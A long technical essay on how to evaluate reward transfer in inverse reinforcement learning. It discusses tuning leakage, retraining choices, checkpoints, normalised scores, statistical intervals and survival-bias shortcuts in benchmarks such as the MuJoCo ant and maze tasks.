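Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings that all produce equally poor rewards, and runs each once. If the scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 50, the best of the 20 will typically score about 193. A second run of that setting would score around 100 on average.

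New runs solve only part of the problem, however. Choosing by true return in the target also tends to select a reward that works there by luck, and that reward will keep scoring well however often the researcher repeats the run.

Picking the best run has a similar effect. In an appendix, Ni and colleagues report a score of 232.5 for f-IRL on the disabled ant, compared with 141.1 in the main text. The higher score comes from the best single run with up to 50 demonstrations, but the table repeats the other methods' scores from the main text. Ni and colleagues conclude that f-IRL beats the other methods by a large margin when it has more demonstrations. The extra demonstrations may have helped, but the comparison can't separate their effect from that of picking the best run.

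Other cases are harder to judge. Qureshi and colleagues used different values for EAIRL's transfer tests than for imitation, including a weight of 1.0 instead of 0.001. They explain that the smaller values made the policy learn faster, but not how they chose the larger ones. Hoshino and colleagues stopped reward learning after 500,000 steps in the transfer tests, half as many as in their other experiments, to keep the reward from fitting the current policy too closely. That reason is sensible, but if they chose the cut-off using transfer scores, the choice leaked information from the target.

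Unequal tuning can mislead even without leakage. Hoshino and colleagues tuned AIRL's learning rates but ran f-IRL with its original settings, which Ni and colleagues had chosen for other tasks. In the maze, f-IRL scored −120.0, far below the −32.1 that DAC's old policy scored without retraining. Before attributing f-IRL's low score to its reward, one would want to know whether f-IRL had learned to solve the original maze.

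The simplest way to avoid leakage is to choose all the settings in the source environment. Arnob compared four ways of calculating the reward on the healthy ant and used the best one in both transfer tests. The choice relied on the true reward and only one run per version, but it did not use the target environments.

In a real application, even the source environment's true reward would be unknown, so it could not be used for tuning. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) studied this problem for imitation in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*. They trained more than 10,000 agents and tested substitutes for the true return, such as how closely an agent's behaviour resembles the demonstrations. These substitutes often led to settings that were good enough. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) compared more than 50 design choices in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation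 Learning?* and found that results from computer-generated demonstrations poorly predicted results from human ones. Both studies show how much a baseline's score can depend on choices that papers often leave out, though neither studied transfer to new dynamics.

Tuning in the source environment can also mislead, because the setting that imitates best there may learn the reward that transfers worst. On the ordinary ant, Fu and colleagues' action-based version of AIRL scored higher than the state-only version. Qureshi and colleagues found the same, with scores of 645.9 for the action-based version and 271.3 for the state-only one. A researcher using these scores to choose would have picked the action-based version, which did much worse on the disabled ant in both papers.

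A third environment avoids this problem. The researcher tunes on one altered environment and reports scores from another not used for tuning. With the ant, that could mean choosing the settings with the front legs disabled and then scoring the method with the hind legs disabled. In a maze with four layouts, one can be the source, one can be for tuning and two for the final scores. The true reward still helps to choose the settings, but a learned reward that does well in the tuning environment by luck now has to work in another environment too. Each baseline should go through the same procedure, with the same number of settings to try.

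## Retraining on the learned reward

After choosing the settings and learning the reward, the tester uses that reward to train a new policy in the target environment. The same discriminator can lead to a good or a bad policy, depending on which of its outputs the tester uses as the reward, when during training the discriminator was saved, and how the new policy is trained.

### Which output to use as the reward

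During reward learning, AIRL's policy trains on the discriminator's full score:

log D − log(1 − D) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) − log π(a|s)

Here g is the reward term and the two h terms are shaping terms. The last term is larger for actions the policy rarely takes, so it acts as a bonus for randomness. Fu and colleagues trained their new policies on g alone.

Keeping the shaping terms should do little harm in long episodes. They take the next state as an input, so they also cancel in the target environment if γ is unchanged. They may still speed up or slow down learning.

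Keeping the old policy's probabilities in the formula can erase the expert's preferences from the reward. Suppose the expert goes left 90 per cent of the time in some state and right 10 per cent, and the old policy copies this exactly. The g and h terms then add up to log 0.9 = −0.11 for left and log 0.1 = −2.30 for right. Subtracting log π adds back 0.11 and 2.30, so both actions score 0. If the formula instead uses the new policy's probabilities and updates them during training, the last term is again only a bonus for randomness, and g can guide the policy.

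The pseudocode in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the full score but doesn't specify which policy's probabilities go into it. The method did well in experiments, so the code probably doesn't use the old policy's probabilities, but someone working from the pseudocode alone could easily make that mistake.

Using g alone leaves a smaller problem, because AIRL at best recovers the true reward up to an added constant. The constant makes no difference if all episodes have the same length, but in the standard ant task an episode ends early if the ant becomes unhealthy, for example by jumping too high or collapsing. If the constant makes the reward negative at every step, the ant may do best by ending the episode immediately. Giving all episodes the same length avoids this.

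### Starting from scratch

The new policy normally starts with random weights, because if it started from the old policy, some of its score could come from behaviour it already had. But starting from scratch risks a relearning failure, in which the learned reward can't train a new policy even though the policy trained alongside it did well.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied these failures without changing the environment. They learned rewards from preferences between pairs of short clips of behaviour, rather than from demonstrations. If the clips have total rewards R₁ and R₂, the model assumes that the labeller prefers clip 1 with probability

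exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

A lead of 2 in total reward therefore gives a clip an 88 per cent chance of being preferred. The labeller was a program that applied this formula to the true reward. The sampler, a policy trained on the latest version of the learned reward, produced new clips for comparison. After many rounds, McKinney and colleagues froze the learned reward and trained new policies, called relearners, on it.

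The HalfCheetah experiment used 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips and varied how long the sampler trained, up to 8 million steps in total. It produced ten learned rewards at each training length, and five relearners were trained on each reward. Longer training produced better samplers but worse relearners, so ranking the rewards by their samplers' performance would have put them in the wrong order.

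McKinney and colleagues suggest that the clips explain this. Clips from an 8-million-step run they examined mostly showed high-scoring behaviour, while those from a 1-million-step run covered a much wider range. The reward network in the longer run may have learned to tell good gaits apart without learning how a bad gait becomes a good one. Adding clips of clumsy behaviour to the longer run could test this hypothesis.

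The HalfCheetah result leaves open whether the rewards favoured the wrong behaviour or the relearners failed to find the behaviour the rewards favoured. McKinney and colleagues ruled out the second possibility in a grid experiment by computing the relearner's policy directly from the reward. The grid had two rooms joined by a narrow gap, and the agent earned its reward by staying in the inside room. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

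The samplers had rarely visited the outside room, so the data barely constrained the rewards there. Some networks gave outside cells higher rewards than any inside cell, and the relearners went there to collect them. When McKinney and colleagues averaged the outputs of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, while the samplers barely changed. Averaging helps because the networks are unlikely to make the same large error in the same cell.

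On a smaller grid, longer sampler training did not lower the relearners' scores. This held even though the learned reward drifted away from the true one after 400,000 steps, as measured by a distance that ignores shaping and scale.

These failures all occurred in an unchanged environment, so a change in dynamics can't explain them. In a transfer test, the same failure would look as if the reward had encoded the old dynamics, unless the tester had also trained a new policy on the learned reward in the source environment. The results may not carry over exactly to rewards learned from demonstrations. But AIRL's discriminator can also lose information about clumsy behaviour, which is why Fu and colleagues mixed in samples from older policies.

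### Which algorithm trains the policy

AIRL needs a reinforcement-learning algorithm in the source environment to train the policy alongside the reward, and the tester needs one in the target environment for retraining. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and SAC in both roles. PPO is on-policy, meaning it learns from experience the latest policy has just collected and then discards it. SAC is off-policy, meaning it stores experience and reuses it many times, so it usually needs fewer steps. SAC also adds a bonus for randomness to the reward.

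*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, describes the same experiment in more detail. Three of its five environment pairs were mazes: the original pair with a moved barrier, and two transfers to a more complicated maze. In the other two, the source was the ordinary ant, and the target was either the disabled ant or one with legs twice as long. New policies trained for a million steps, with five random seeds per method, and the oracle trained with SAC.

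| Algorithm in the source | Algorithm in the target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | SAC | Closest to the oracle on all five pairs |
| PPO | PPO | Also did well on the original maze pair, but fell behind on the others |
| SAC | SAC | Poor |
| SAC | PPO | Poor |

Both papers report learning curves rather than final scores, and describe the PPO–SAC combination as "closely matching" the oracle. This may overstate its performance on the ants. In the main plots, the vertical axes reach 800 for the disabled ant and 3,000 for the long-legged one, but in a separate plot of the PPO–SAC combination alone, they stop at 600 and 1,750. The ants trained on the learned reward therefore probably scored well below the oracle.

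The most informative comparison is between the two rows with SAC in the target. The new policies trained the same way, so the difference must come from the rewards. The two rows with PPO in the source are harder to interpret because no oracle was trained with PPO. A million steps may be too few for PPO even on the true reward, in which case we can't infer anything about the learned reward from PPO's low scores.

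### Why rewards learned with SAC transferred badly

*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that training variance disrupts AIRL's careful matching of the policy to the reward. Some off-policy algorithms introduce this variance by weighting each stored action by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that took it. Suppose the older policy chose two actions equally often, and the current one chooses them 90 and 10 per cent of the time. The weights are then 1.8 and 0.2. They average 1 under the older policy but have a variance of 0.64, which makes the updates noisier. If the two policies are identical, both weights are 1 and the variance is zero.

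The argument doesn't fit the algorithms in the experiment very well. Standard SAC doesn't use these weights, because it draws new actions from the current policy when it updates its estimates at stored states. PPO does use them because it makes several updates on each batch of experience, but it limits their effect. The paper also doesn't measure the variance in its experiments.

Zhang and colleagues instead blame SAC's bonus for randomness. They derive that a reward learned with SAC contains an extra term,

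γα E[log π(a′|s′)]

where α is the weight of the bonus and the average is over the next state s′ and the expert's next action a′. This term depends on where actions lead in the source environment, so it could mislead a new policy when the dynamics change.

However, the derivation assumes an expert that is optimal without the bonus. If every state has a single best action, that expert takes it with probability 1, so the logarithm is zero and the extra term vanishes. Fu and colleagues also used a bonus for randomness when they learned their maze reward, which transferred almost perfectly. The bonus alone therefore can't be enough to prevent transfer.

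Replacing SAC with an off-policy algorithm that has no such bonus would help separate the two explanations. Zhang and colleagues tried one, TD3, but its returns in the source maze varied so much across ten seeds that it was unsuitable for a transfer test.

A failure to relearn is another plausible explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that AIRL imitated experts faster and better with SAC than with PPO on four other robots. A policy that improves quickly gives the discriminator fewer examples of clumsy behaviour, much as the long-trained samplers did on HalfCheetah. SAC may also never have learned the source tasks properly. Neither paper rules this out, since neither reports how well AIRL with SAC did in the source mazes or on the ordinary ant.

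Training a new policy from scratch on the SAC-learned reward in the source environment would help explain the low score in the target environment. If the reward works in the source but fails in the target, it probably encodes the old dynamics. If it fails in both, the change in dynamics isn't needed to explain the low score.

Even without a settled explanation, the experiment offers a likely reason why Arnob's SAC version of AIRL failed to teach the disabled ant.

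### Which checkpoint to use

The reward network changes during training, so the tester has to choose a saved version, or checkpoint. A reward that transfers well at one checkpoint might fail at the next.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether transfer depends on which reward checkpoint is used, for the PPO–SAC combination. In the mazes, they used the final reward at 5 million steps and five random checkpoints from the last million. For the ant, they did the same between 9 and 10 million steps. They report good transfer from all of them, so the main result doesn't seem to depend on a lucky checkpoint.

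The test covers only the last fifth of training in the mazes and the last tenth for the ant. Zhang and colleagues write that the ant's reward was still developing after 4 million steps and fully learned after 9 million, but they don't explain how they decided this. If they used transfer scores, that was a form of tuning leakage. A tester can avoid this by always using the last checkpoint, or by training new policies in the source environment and using their performance to choose a checkpoint.

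### How long to train

Longer training can improve a policy's performance on the task, but it can also lead the policy to exploit errors in the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports both effects. Its method starts with a flawed human-written reward and learns a correction from preferences. In a simulator of insulin treatment for diabetes, for example, the original reward prioritized the cost of treatment over the patient's health.

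New policies were trained from scratch on the repaired rewards in three simulators, with three random seeds each, and for longer than during the repair. The environments didn't change. At the original training length, the new policies were close to optimal in all three simulators. With further training, performance improved in the pandemic policy simulator, held steady or improved in the motorway traffic simulator, and eventually got worse in the insulin simulator.

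Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest training new policies for the same number of steps as during reward learning. This limit is hard to apply to a transfer test because the target task may take longer to learn. A disabled ant has to find a new gait, and stopping training before it does could make a good reward look bad. The insulin result is also a reason to doubt the reward and not just the training length, since a correct reward should remain safe to train on. Training on the true reward for the same number of steps would show whether the algorithm itself becomes unstable.

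Testers should therefore plot the true return over all of training. Suppose a policy's true return climbs to 300 after 400,000 steps and then falls to 50 by one million steps. Reporting the best point gives 300, but someone using the learned reward in practice would see only the learned return, which might still be rising, so they wouldn't know to stop there.

Picking the best point on the curve also inflates the score by chance, as picking the best of many settings does. The main score should come from a stopping point fixed in advance, with the full curve reported alongside it.

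### What a low score means

A low true return at the end of training can have at least three causes. The learned reward may favour the wrong behaviour, the policy may need more training steps, or the policy may have explored too little to find the behaviour the reward favours. The oracle's learning curve helps distinguish these causes if the oracle uses the same algorithm, settings and number of steps as the new policy.

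| Oracle's true return | New policy | Likely cause of the low score |
|---|---|---|
| Stays close to a random policy's | Any result | The algorithm can't learn the task in this budget, even from the true reward |
| Still rising at the end | Learned return still rising | Too little training |
| Levels off at a high value early on | Learned return still rising | This reward takes longer to learn from |
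| Levels off at a high value early on | Learned return has levelled off | Wrong reward, or poor exploration under this reward |

In the last case, the tester can run the oracle's policy and score it by the learned reward. Suppose the new policy has a learned return of 50 and a true return of 100, while the oracle has a true return of 400. If the oracle's learned return is 80, the learned reward scores the better behaviour higher, and training failed to find it because of poor exploration or some other problem. If the oracle's learned return is 30, the learned reward scores the worse behaviour higher, and more training is unlikely to help.

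Both policies should start from the same states for this comparison, and the learned return should leave out any bonus for randomness. The check also works for a single run, so the tester can use it to find out why one seed failed when the others succeeded.

A policy trained on the learned reward can fail to find good behaviour even when the oracle succeeds, because some rewards give an untrained policy much less guidance than others. A reward that is zero everywhere except at the exit of a maze has the same best route as one that rises steadily towards the exit, but with the first, an agent moving at random may never reach the exit. Before rejecting the reward, the tester might try a different algorithm or a longer run, and should make the same changes for the oracle.

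### Learning the reward and the policy together

All these experiments finish learning the reward before training the new policy. Any error in the reward then stays uncorrected, and the policy trains on the reward as if it were correct. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with solving for the reward and the target policy jointly.

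They work with recorded data only. The learner has expert demonstrations from the source environment and records of less expert behaviour from the target, without rewards, and can't practise in either. From the source data, it estimates a value q₁(s, a) for each state and action, and turns these values into a reward:

r(s, a) = q₁(s, a) − q₁(s, a₀) + g(s)

Here a₀ is a reference action and g(s) is its reward, which the method assumes is known. This assumption determines which reward the learner should return out of the many that fit the demonstrations.

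The values should satisfy an equation that links each state to the ones that follow, but a fitted solution leaves a small mismatch. In the two-stage method, this mismatch carries into the reward and then into the target policy's values. The joint method solves the source and target equations together, and Hao and colleagues prove that the mismatch then has no direct first-order effect on the target values. Halving a small mismatch roughly halves the resulting error in the two-stage method but quarters it in the joint method. Errors in estimating the source and target dynamics affect both methods.

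The test used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states. The eight actions were the combinations of giving or withholding antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The reference action was no treatment. The target environment had slightly different transition probabilities and a discount factor of 0.975 instead of 0.95.

The table shows averages over 100 runs with the smallest demonstration set, 2,500 episodes. Each row uses a different weight for the target policy's randomness bonus. Suboptimality, which Hao and colleagues call regret, includes this bonus. Value error is the average squared error in the estimated value of each state.

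| Weight of randomness bonus | Suboptimality, two-stage | Suboptimality, joint | Value error, two-stage | Value error, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.171 | 0.168 | 83.4 | 6.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 | 72.8 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 | 22.6 | 2.9 |

The joint method reduced the value error by 87 to 92 per cent but suboptimality by only 1 to 4 per cent. This is possible because a policy depends on how the values of actions compare. If a method overestimates every action's value by 9, the value error is 81 but the best action stays the same. At the lowest bonus weight, differences between the learned and best policies contributed only about 0.016 to the value error under either method.

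The joint method therefore predicted how patients would fare under the reward much more accurately, but chose only slightly better treatments. There is no score for a random policy or for the unchanged source expert, so it is hard to judge whether a suboptimality of 0.168 is good. The change in dynamics was also mild. For each state and action, it moved an average of 1.5 per cent of the probability to different next states, so the source expert might have done well too. When Hao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a change about six times larger, the joint method again did better.

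Hao and colleagues also scored the methods with a different reward from the simulator's original one, which gives +1 when a patient is ready for discharge and −1 when at least two vital signs are abnormal. They used the original reward to create the expert, then applied their formula to the expert's exact policy and scored all the methods by the resulting reward. The experiment therefore measures how much error comes from limited data. It doesn't test whether the learned policies achieve the simulator's original goal for patients in the changed environment.

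Hao and colleagues also measured error in the learned reward, which did not always match performance. A third method, which starts from the two-stage solution and corrects it jointly, had the same suboptimality as the joint method at the lowest bonus weight, 0.168. But its squared reward error was 18.6, compared with 4.8 for the joint method and 5.6 for the two-stage method. Most of the difference came from poor estimates for the no-treatment action, which the formula subtracts from the estimates for every other action.

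Removing a penalty that keeps the source values small had a similar effect. The joint method still found good target policies, but its reward became much less accurate. A good policy is therefore weak evidence that the reward is right when a method adjusts the two together. A better test would be to freeze the learned reward and train a new policy on it in another environment.

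## Scoring policies by the true reward

The new policy's true return combines several quantities into one number, and its size depends on simulator details that papers rarely mention. An average return that looks precise may also come from only one learned reward.

### What the true return contains

Farama Foundation's *Ant*, the documentation page for the standard ant, gives the reward for one step as

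reward = healthy bonus + forward speed − control cost − contact cost

The healthy bonus is 1 for each step in which the torso stays between 0.2 and 1.0 metres high. Forward speed is in metres per second. The control cost is half the sum of the squared actions at the eight hinges. The contact cost is 0.0005 times the sum of the squared contact forces, after the simulator limits each force to between −1 and 1. An episode lasts 1,000 steps of 0.05 seconds each, unless the torso leaves the allowed height range, which ends it early.

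Suppose an ant walks at half a metre per second and uses an action of 0.3 at every hinge. In 50 seconds it covers 25 metres, earning 500 for speed and 1,000 for staying healthy. The control cost is 0.5 × 8 × 0.3² = 0.36 per step, or 360 in total. The contact cost can't exceed 39, because there are 78 force values and each adds at most 0.0005 per step. The return is therefore between 1,101 and 1,140, and an ant standing still would also earn most of that.

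The control cost depends on the action the policy outputs, not on the resulting torque, so actions sent to a disabled leg are still penalized in full. With four disabled hinges and actions of 0.3, this penalty totals 180 per episode. A policy trained on the true reward can learn to stop sending those actions, but a state-only reward gives it no incentive to stop. If the modified ant of Fu and colleagues has a similar control cost, part of the gap between AIRL's 130.3 and the oracle's 315.5 may come from this penalty rather than from slow crawling.

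A tester can find out by reporting the reward terms separately, since the standard simulator provides each one at every step. Distance travelled would be the most useful addition because it means the same thing however the other terms are weighted.

### One name, several rewards

The released instructions for *f-IRL* use CustomAnt-v0 as the source environment and DisabledAnt-v0 as the target, and credit AIRL's code for part of the environment files. The paper's benchmark without transfer uses the standard Ant-v2, where the expert scored 5,926. A score of 141.1 on the disabled ant therefore can't be compared with the paper's results on Ant-v2.

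The published scores also suggest that the modified ant's reward differs from the standard formula. Under that formula, an ant that stood still for a full episode would earn about 1,000, more than three times the oracle's 315.5. An oracle trained on it should have learned to score at least that much. The modified ant probably either has no healthy bonus or has much shorter episodes.

The standard ant has also changed over the years. The table shows the return that different versions would give to the walking ant from the example and to an ant that stands still without using its motors.

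| Version of the ant | Walking | Standing still |
|---|---|---|
| Ant-v5, default settings | 1,101 to 1,140 | 961 to 1,000 |
| Ant-v4, default settings (no contact cost) | 1,140 | 1,000 |
| Ant-v2 or v3 with MuJoCo 2.0 (contact forces always zero) | 1,140 | 1,000 |
| Ant-v3 in *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* | 500 | 0 |

The last row comes from *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023), which sets the healthy bonus and both costs to zero. It also ends an episode only after the ant has been upside down for a second, so the ant can recover from a fall. A reader who sees only "Ant-v3" in a results table can't tell that either change was made.

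The zero contact forces were a bug. In the GitHub discussion *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, one user calls comparisons with results from earlier MuJoCo versions "pointless", though comparisons between methods on the same version remain valid. The direct effect on the return is small for an expert that scores 6,000, but 39 points would be almost a third of AIRL's 130.3. The bug also sets 84 of the policy's 111 inputs to zero, which may change what the policy learns.

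The versions also differ in the healthy bonus, which the simulator gave even to unhealthy ants before version 5. This matters to testers who turn off early termination to give all episodes the same length. An ant that collapses in the first second then still receives the full 1,000 in version 4, but almost none of it in version 5. With early termination on, the difference hardly matters because the episode stops when the ant becomes unhealthy.

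### Normalised scores

Dividing by the oracle's score doesn't remove these differences, but it makes results easier to interpret within one experiment. The usual formula is

normalised score = (learned − floor) / (oracle − floor)

where "learned" is the true return of the policy trained on the learned reward, and the floor is a reference score that counts as zero. With GAIL's policy transfer as the floor, state-only AIRL's score in the 2017 maze is

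(−8.82 + 29.9) / (−8.45 + 29.9) = 21.08 / 21.45 = 98 per cent

and its score on the disabled ant is

(130.3 + 58.8) / (315.5 + 58.8) = 189.1 / 374.3 = 51 per cent

The next table repeats the calculation with other floors.

| Floor | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| A return of zero | 104% | 41% |
| GAIL's policy transfer | 98% | 51% |
| −29.9, the maze score that *f-IRL* lists for the ant | – | 46% |
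| An invented policy that scores −500 | – | 77% |

Zero is a poor floor for normalised scores because a return of zero doesn't mark any particular level of performance. In the maze, where all the returns are negative, using zero puts AIRL above the oracle and gives state-only GAN-GCL, the worst method in the table, 495 per cent. The mistake is easy to miss on the ant, where the result is a plausible 41 per cent.

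A low floor makes every method look better. State-only AIRL falls 185.2 points short of the oracle whatever the floor, but a lower floor widens the range, so the shortfall looks smaller. Using a badly trained imitator as the policy-transfer baseline could therefore make a mediocre result look good without changing the learned reward.

Random policies and policy transfer are both sensible floors, but they give different measures. Suppose a random policy scores 0 in the target, the old policy 80 and the oracle 100. A new policy that scores 90 gets 90 per cent with the random floor and 50 per cent with the policy-transfer floor. The first figure measures how well the new policy does the task, while the second measures how much of the loss caused by the change in dynamics it recovered. A new policy that scores 75 gets 75 per cent with the random floor but −25 per cent with the policy-transfer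 floor, because it scores lower than the old policy. Once the tester has run both baselines, they can report both figures without further runs.

The second measure becomes unstable when the old policy does well. If the old policy scores 95 and the oracle scores 100, an error of 2 points in the new policy's return moves the normalised score by 40 percentage points.

Scores can also fall below 0 or above 100 per cent, and they should be reported without clipping. In *f-IRL*, new policies trained on the learned reward for the ordinary HalfCheetah earned 102 per cent of the expert's return, which suggests that the expert was slightly short of optimal. Rounding negative scores up to zero, as the same paper does in its main benchmark, hides how badly a method failed.

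### What an average hides

Most papers report the mean true return, but a user may care more about how often the policy succeeds or how badly it can fail. Suppose a tester tries two learned rewards in eight target environments, with scores normalised to 0–100. Reward A scores 75 in all eight, and reward B scores 100 in six and 0 in the other two, so both have a mean of 75.

| Measure | Reward A | Reward B |
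|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 75 | 75 |
| Mean suboptimality | 25 | 25 |
| Success rate, if success means at least 70 | 100% | 75% |
| Success rate, if success means at least 90 | 0% | 75% |
| Worst-case suboptimality | 25 | 100 |

The two rewards have the same mean score, so they also have the same mean suboptimality, which is the oracle's score minus the mean. Their success rates differ, but which reward has the higher rate depends on the threshold, so the tester has to fix the threshold before seeing the results.

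A success rate also measures only whether an agent reaches its goal. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) learned rewards from the routes of Arctic ships, froze them and trained new agents to reach goals held out of training. With one version of AIRL, the new agents reached the goal in 59.1 per cent of episodes, compared with 8.9 per cent for a random policy. But a planning algorithm using the same reward produced complete routes more than ten times the correct length. The trained agents may have taken shorter routes than the planner, but the success rate doesn't show whether they did. This test changed the goals rather than the dynamics.

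Worst-case suboptimality, which Villin and colleagues computed over 1,000 unseen environments, is the strictest of these measures. It is close to what someone would want to know before using a reward in an unknown environment. However, it depends heavily on how many environments are tested. If a reward fails in 1 per cent of environments, a test with five environments will miss the failure 95 per cent of the time, while a test with 1,000 will almost certainly find it. Two worst-case scores are comparable only if they cover the same environments.

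For robots, the worst score may also come from an unlucky training run. To reduce this risk, the tester can train several policies in each target, average their scores, and take the worst average.

### Two sources of randomness

Learning a reward twice gives two different rewards, because the demonstrations, the network's starting weights and the policy's exploration all vary. Training two policies on the same reward also gives different results. Training five policies on one learned reward measures only the variation from policy training. Learning five rewards and training one policy on each also includes the variation from reward learning, so only this experiment shows whether the method would work again for someone who ran it from the beginning.

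If a tester learns m rewards and trains k policies on each, the variance of the overall mean is

σ_R² / m + σ_P² / (m × k)

where σ_R is the standard deviation between rewards and σ_P the standard deviation between policies trained on the same reward. Suppose σ_R is 60 and σ_P is 40. The table compares the true standard error of the mean with the one a researcher would typically calculate by treating every policy as an independent sample.

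| Rewards | Policies per reward | True standard error | Calculated standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 63 | 18 |
| 5 | 1 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 | 5 | 28 | 14 |
| 10 | 3 | 20 | 13 |

The five scores in the first row lie close together because they all depend on the same reward, so the result looks more than three times as precise as it is. Training more policies per reward doesn't help much. With five rewards, going from one policy each to five reduces the standard error only from 32 to 28. Training a few policies per reward is still worthwhile, because it helps distinguish a bad reward from a bad training run. McKinney and colleagues used this nested design in their HalfCheetah experiment.

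A tester could turn such an experiment into a confidence interval as follows:

1. Learn ten rewards with different random seeds and separately collected demonstrations.
2. Train three policies on each reward in the target environment, and average each policy's true return over many episodes.
3. Average the three policies for each reward, which leaves ten numbers.
4. Draw ten of these numbers at random, allowing repeats, and take their mean. Repeat this several thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the means is the interval.

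The last step is a bootstrap. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommends a stratified bootstrap for results that cover several tasks, resampling runs separately within each task. That would be wrong for a transfer test that uses the same learned reward in several targets, because a bad reward may lower the scores in all of them. The tester should instead resample the learned rewards, keeping each reward's scores from all targets together.

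Agarwal and colleagues checked their intervals by repeatedly drawing small sets from 200 runs of one algorithm. The intervals were good with as few as ten runs per task but too narrow with three. But their scores combine many tasks, while a transfer test often has only one or two targets. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that on a single small task, PuddleWorld, it took about 20 runs to get accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 to estimate the mean accurately. With ten runs, several common kinds of 95 per cent interval missed the mean of 250 runs.

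Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so a few extreme runs have little effect. But in a transfer test, the extreme runs may be the most important finding. Reward B from the earlier example has an interquartile mean of 100, because the calculation drops both of its failures, while reward A has 75. The interquartile mean is useful for comparing typical performance, but it should be reported with the worst case or the failure rate.

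Even five runs can support a conclusion if the difference is large. If the disabled-ant scores in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* are roughly normal, the 95 per cent interval is about 142 to 209 for state-only AIRL and about 295 to 402 for EAIRL, so the intervals don't overlap. This supports a claim about the methods only if each of the five trials learned its own reward. If all five reused the same learned reward, EAIRL may just have produced one good reward.

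The word "run" is often ambiguous. The ant scores in *oIRL*, for example, are means over 100 runs, which could be 100 trained policies or 100 episodes of a single policy. If they are episodes, even a tiny standard error would show only that the policy behaves consistently.

Recent papers differ in how much they report. Villin and colleagues give standard errors over 20 seeds, each with its own environments and demonstrations. Gui and colleagues report normalised returns and, for their robot arm, success rates. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* relies on learning curves, but two of its tests use the same target maze with rewards learned in different source mazes, so their scores can be compared without normalising. The scores hardly differed, which is some evidence that the reward did not depend on the source layout.

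The Arctic shipping experiment shows why the table should include the spread. It compared AIRL with PEMIRL, a method that also infers the hidden context behind each demonstration. Their success rates were 59.1 ± 1.1 and 59.2 ± 5.2 per cent, respectively. The averages are nearly equal, but someone who could learn only one reward would have more reason to trust AIRL because its results varied less.

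### What a results table needs

- The versions of the environment and physics engine, the weight of every term in the true reward, the episode length and the rule for ending an episode early.
- The raw true returns of a random policy, policy transfer, the oracle and the retrained policy, all in the same target environment.
- The floor used for any normalised score.
- The number of rewards learned, policies trained on each reward, and episodes run with each policy.
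- An interval that treats the learned rewards, rather than the policies, as independent samples.
- The score in the worst target and the share of runs that failed, with a definition of failure chosen in advance.

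## Telling a recovered reward from a lucky one

A wrong reward can pass a transfer test because the chosen target environment doesn't expose the reward's error, or because the test leaks information about the task, for example by ending the episode whenever the robot falls.

### Survival as a shortcut

If an episode ends when the robot falls, any reward that is positive at every step teaches the robot to stay upright, because a fall cuts off all later rewards. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, measured how well a policy can perform from this effect alone. One common version of GAIL uses the reward −log(1 − D), which is never negative because the discriminator's output, D, lies between 0 and 1. They fixed D at 0.5 for every state and action, which makes the reward a constant 0.69, and trained a one-legged hopper on it. The hopper reached a return of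 about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's and more than behavioural cloning achieved, without any demonstrations or discriminator training.

The same bias is also harmful when the agent should finish quickly. In the paper's example, an expert goes from state 1 to state 2, then to a goal that ends the episode. Another policy goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. The best possible discriminator for these two policies gives a reward of 0.69 for the step from 1 to 2, 1.10 for the step to the goal, and close to 0 for the step back. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44, so the learned reward favours the detour. On a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as fast as possible, an agent trained with this formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

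Another common formula, log D, is never positive, so it encourages the agent to end the episode early. AIRL's formula can take either sign, but early in training the discriminator can easily distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn to end the episode early. Retraining on AIRL's reward term g can bias the agent towards either ending episodes early or prolonging them, because g includes an arbitrary constant.

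*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tiny tasks designed to detect this. The agent can move between two states until time runs out, or end the episode early. The reward for every step is +1 in the first task, EarlyTerm+, and −1 in the second, EarlyTerm−. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while a third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. The results of a comparison on a robot that can fall might therefore depend more on the code than on the algorithm.

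A constant positive reward could produce a respectable score on the standard ant without any learning from the expert, because that ant earns about 1,000 for standing still. This is a less likely explanation for the 2017 result, because the modified ant apparently earned little or nothing for staying upright.

Kostrikov and colleagues address this by treating the end of an episode as a state that the agent never leaves, and learning a reward for that state too. According to the documentation of imitation, a software library that includes AIRL and GAIL, this only lets all algorithms exploit the clue equally. The end of an episode still gives a clue about the reward, because the environment's designer chose which outcomes end an episode. In two popular tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car up a hill, a learner needs only the sign of the reward.

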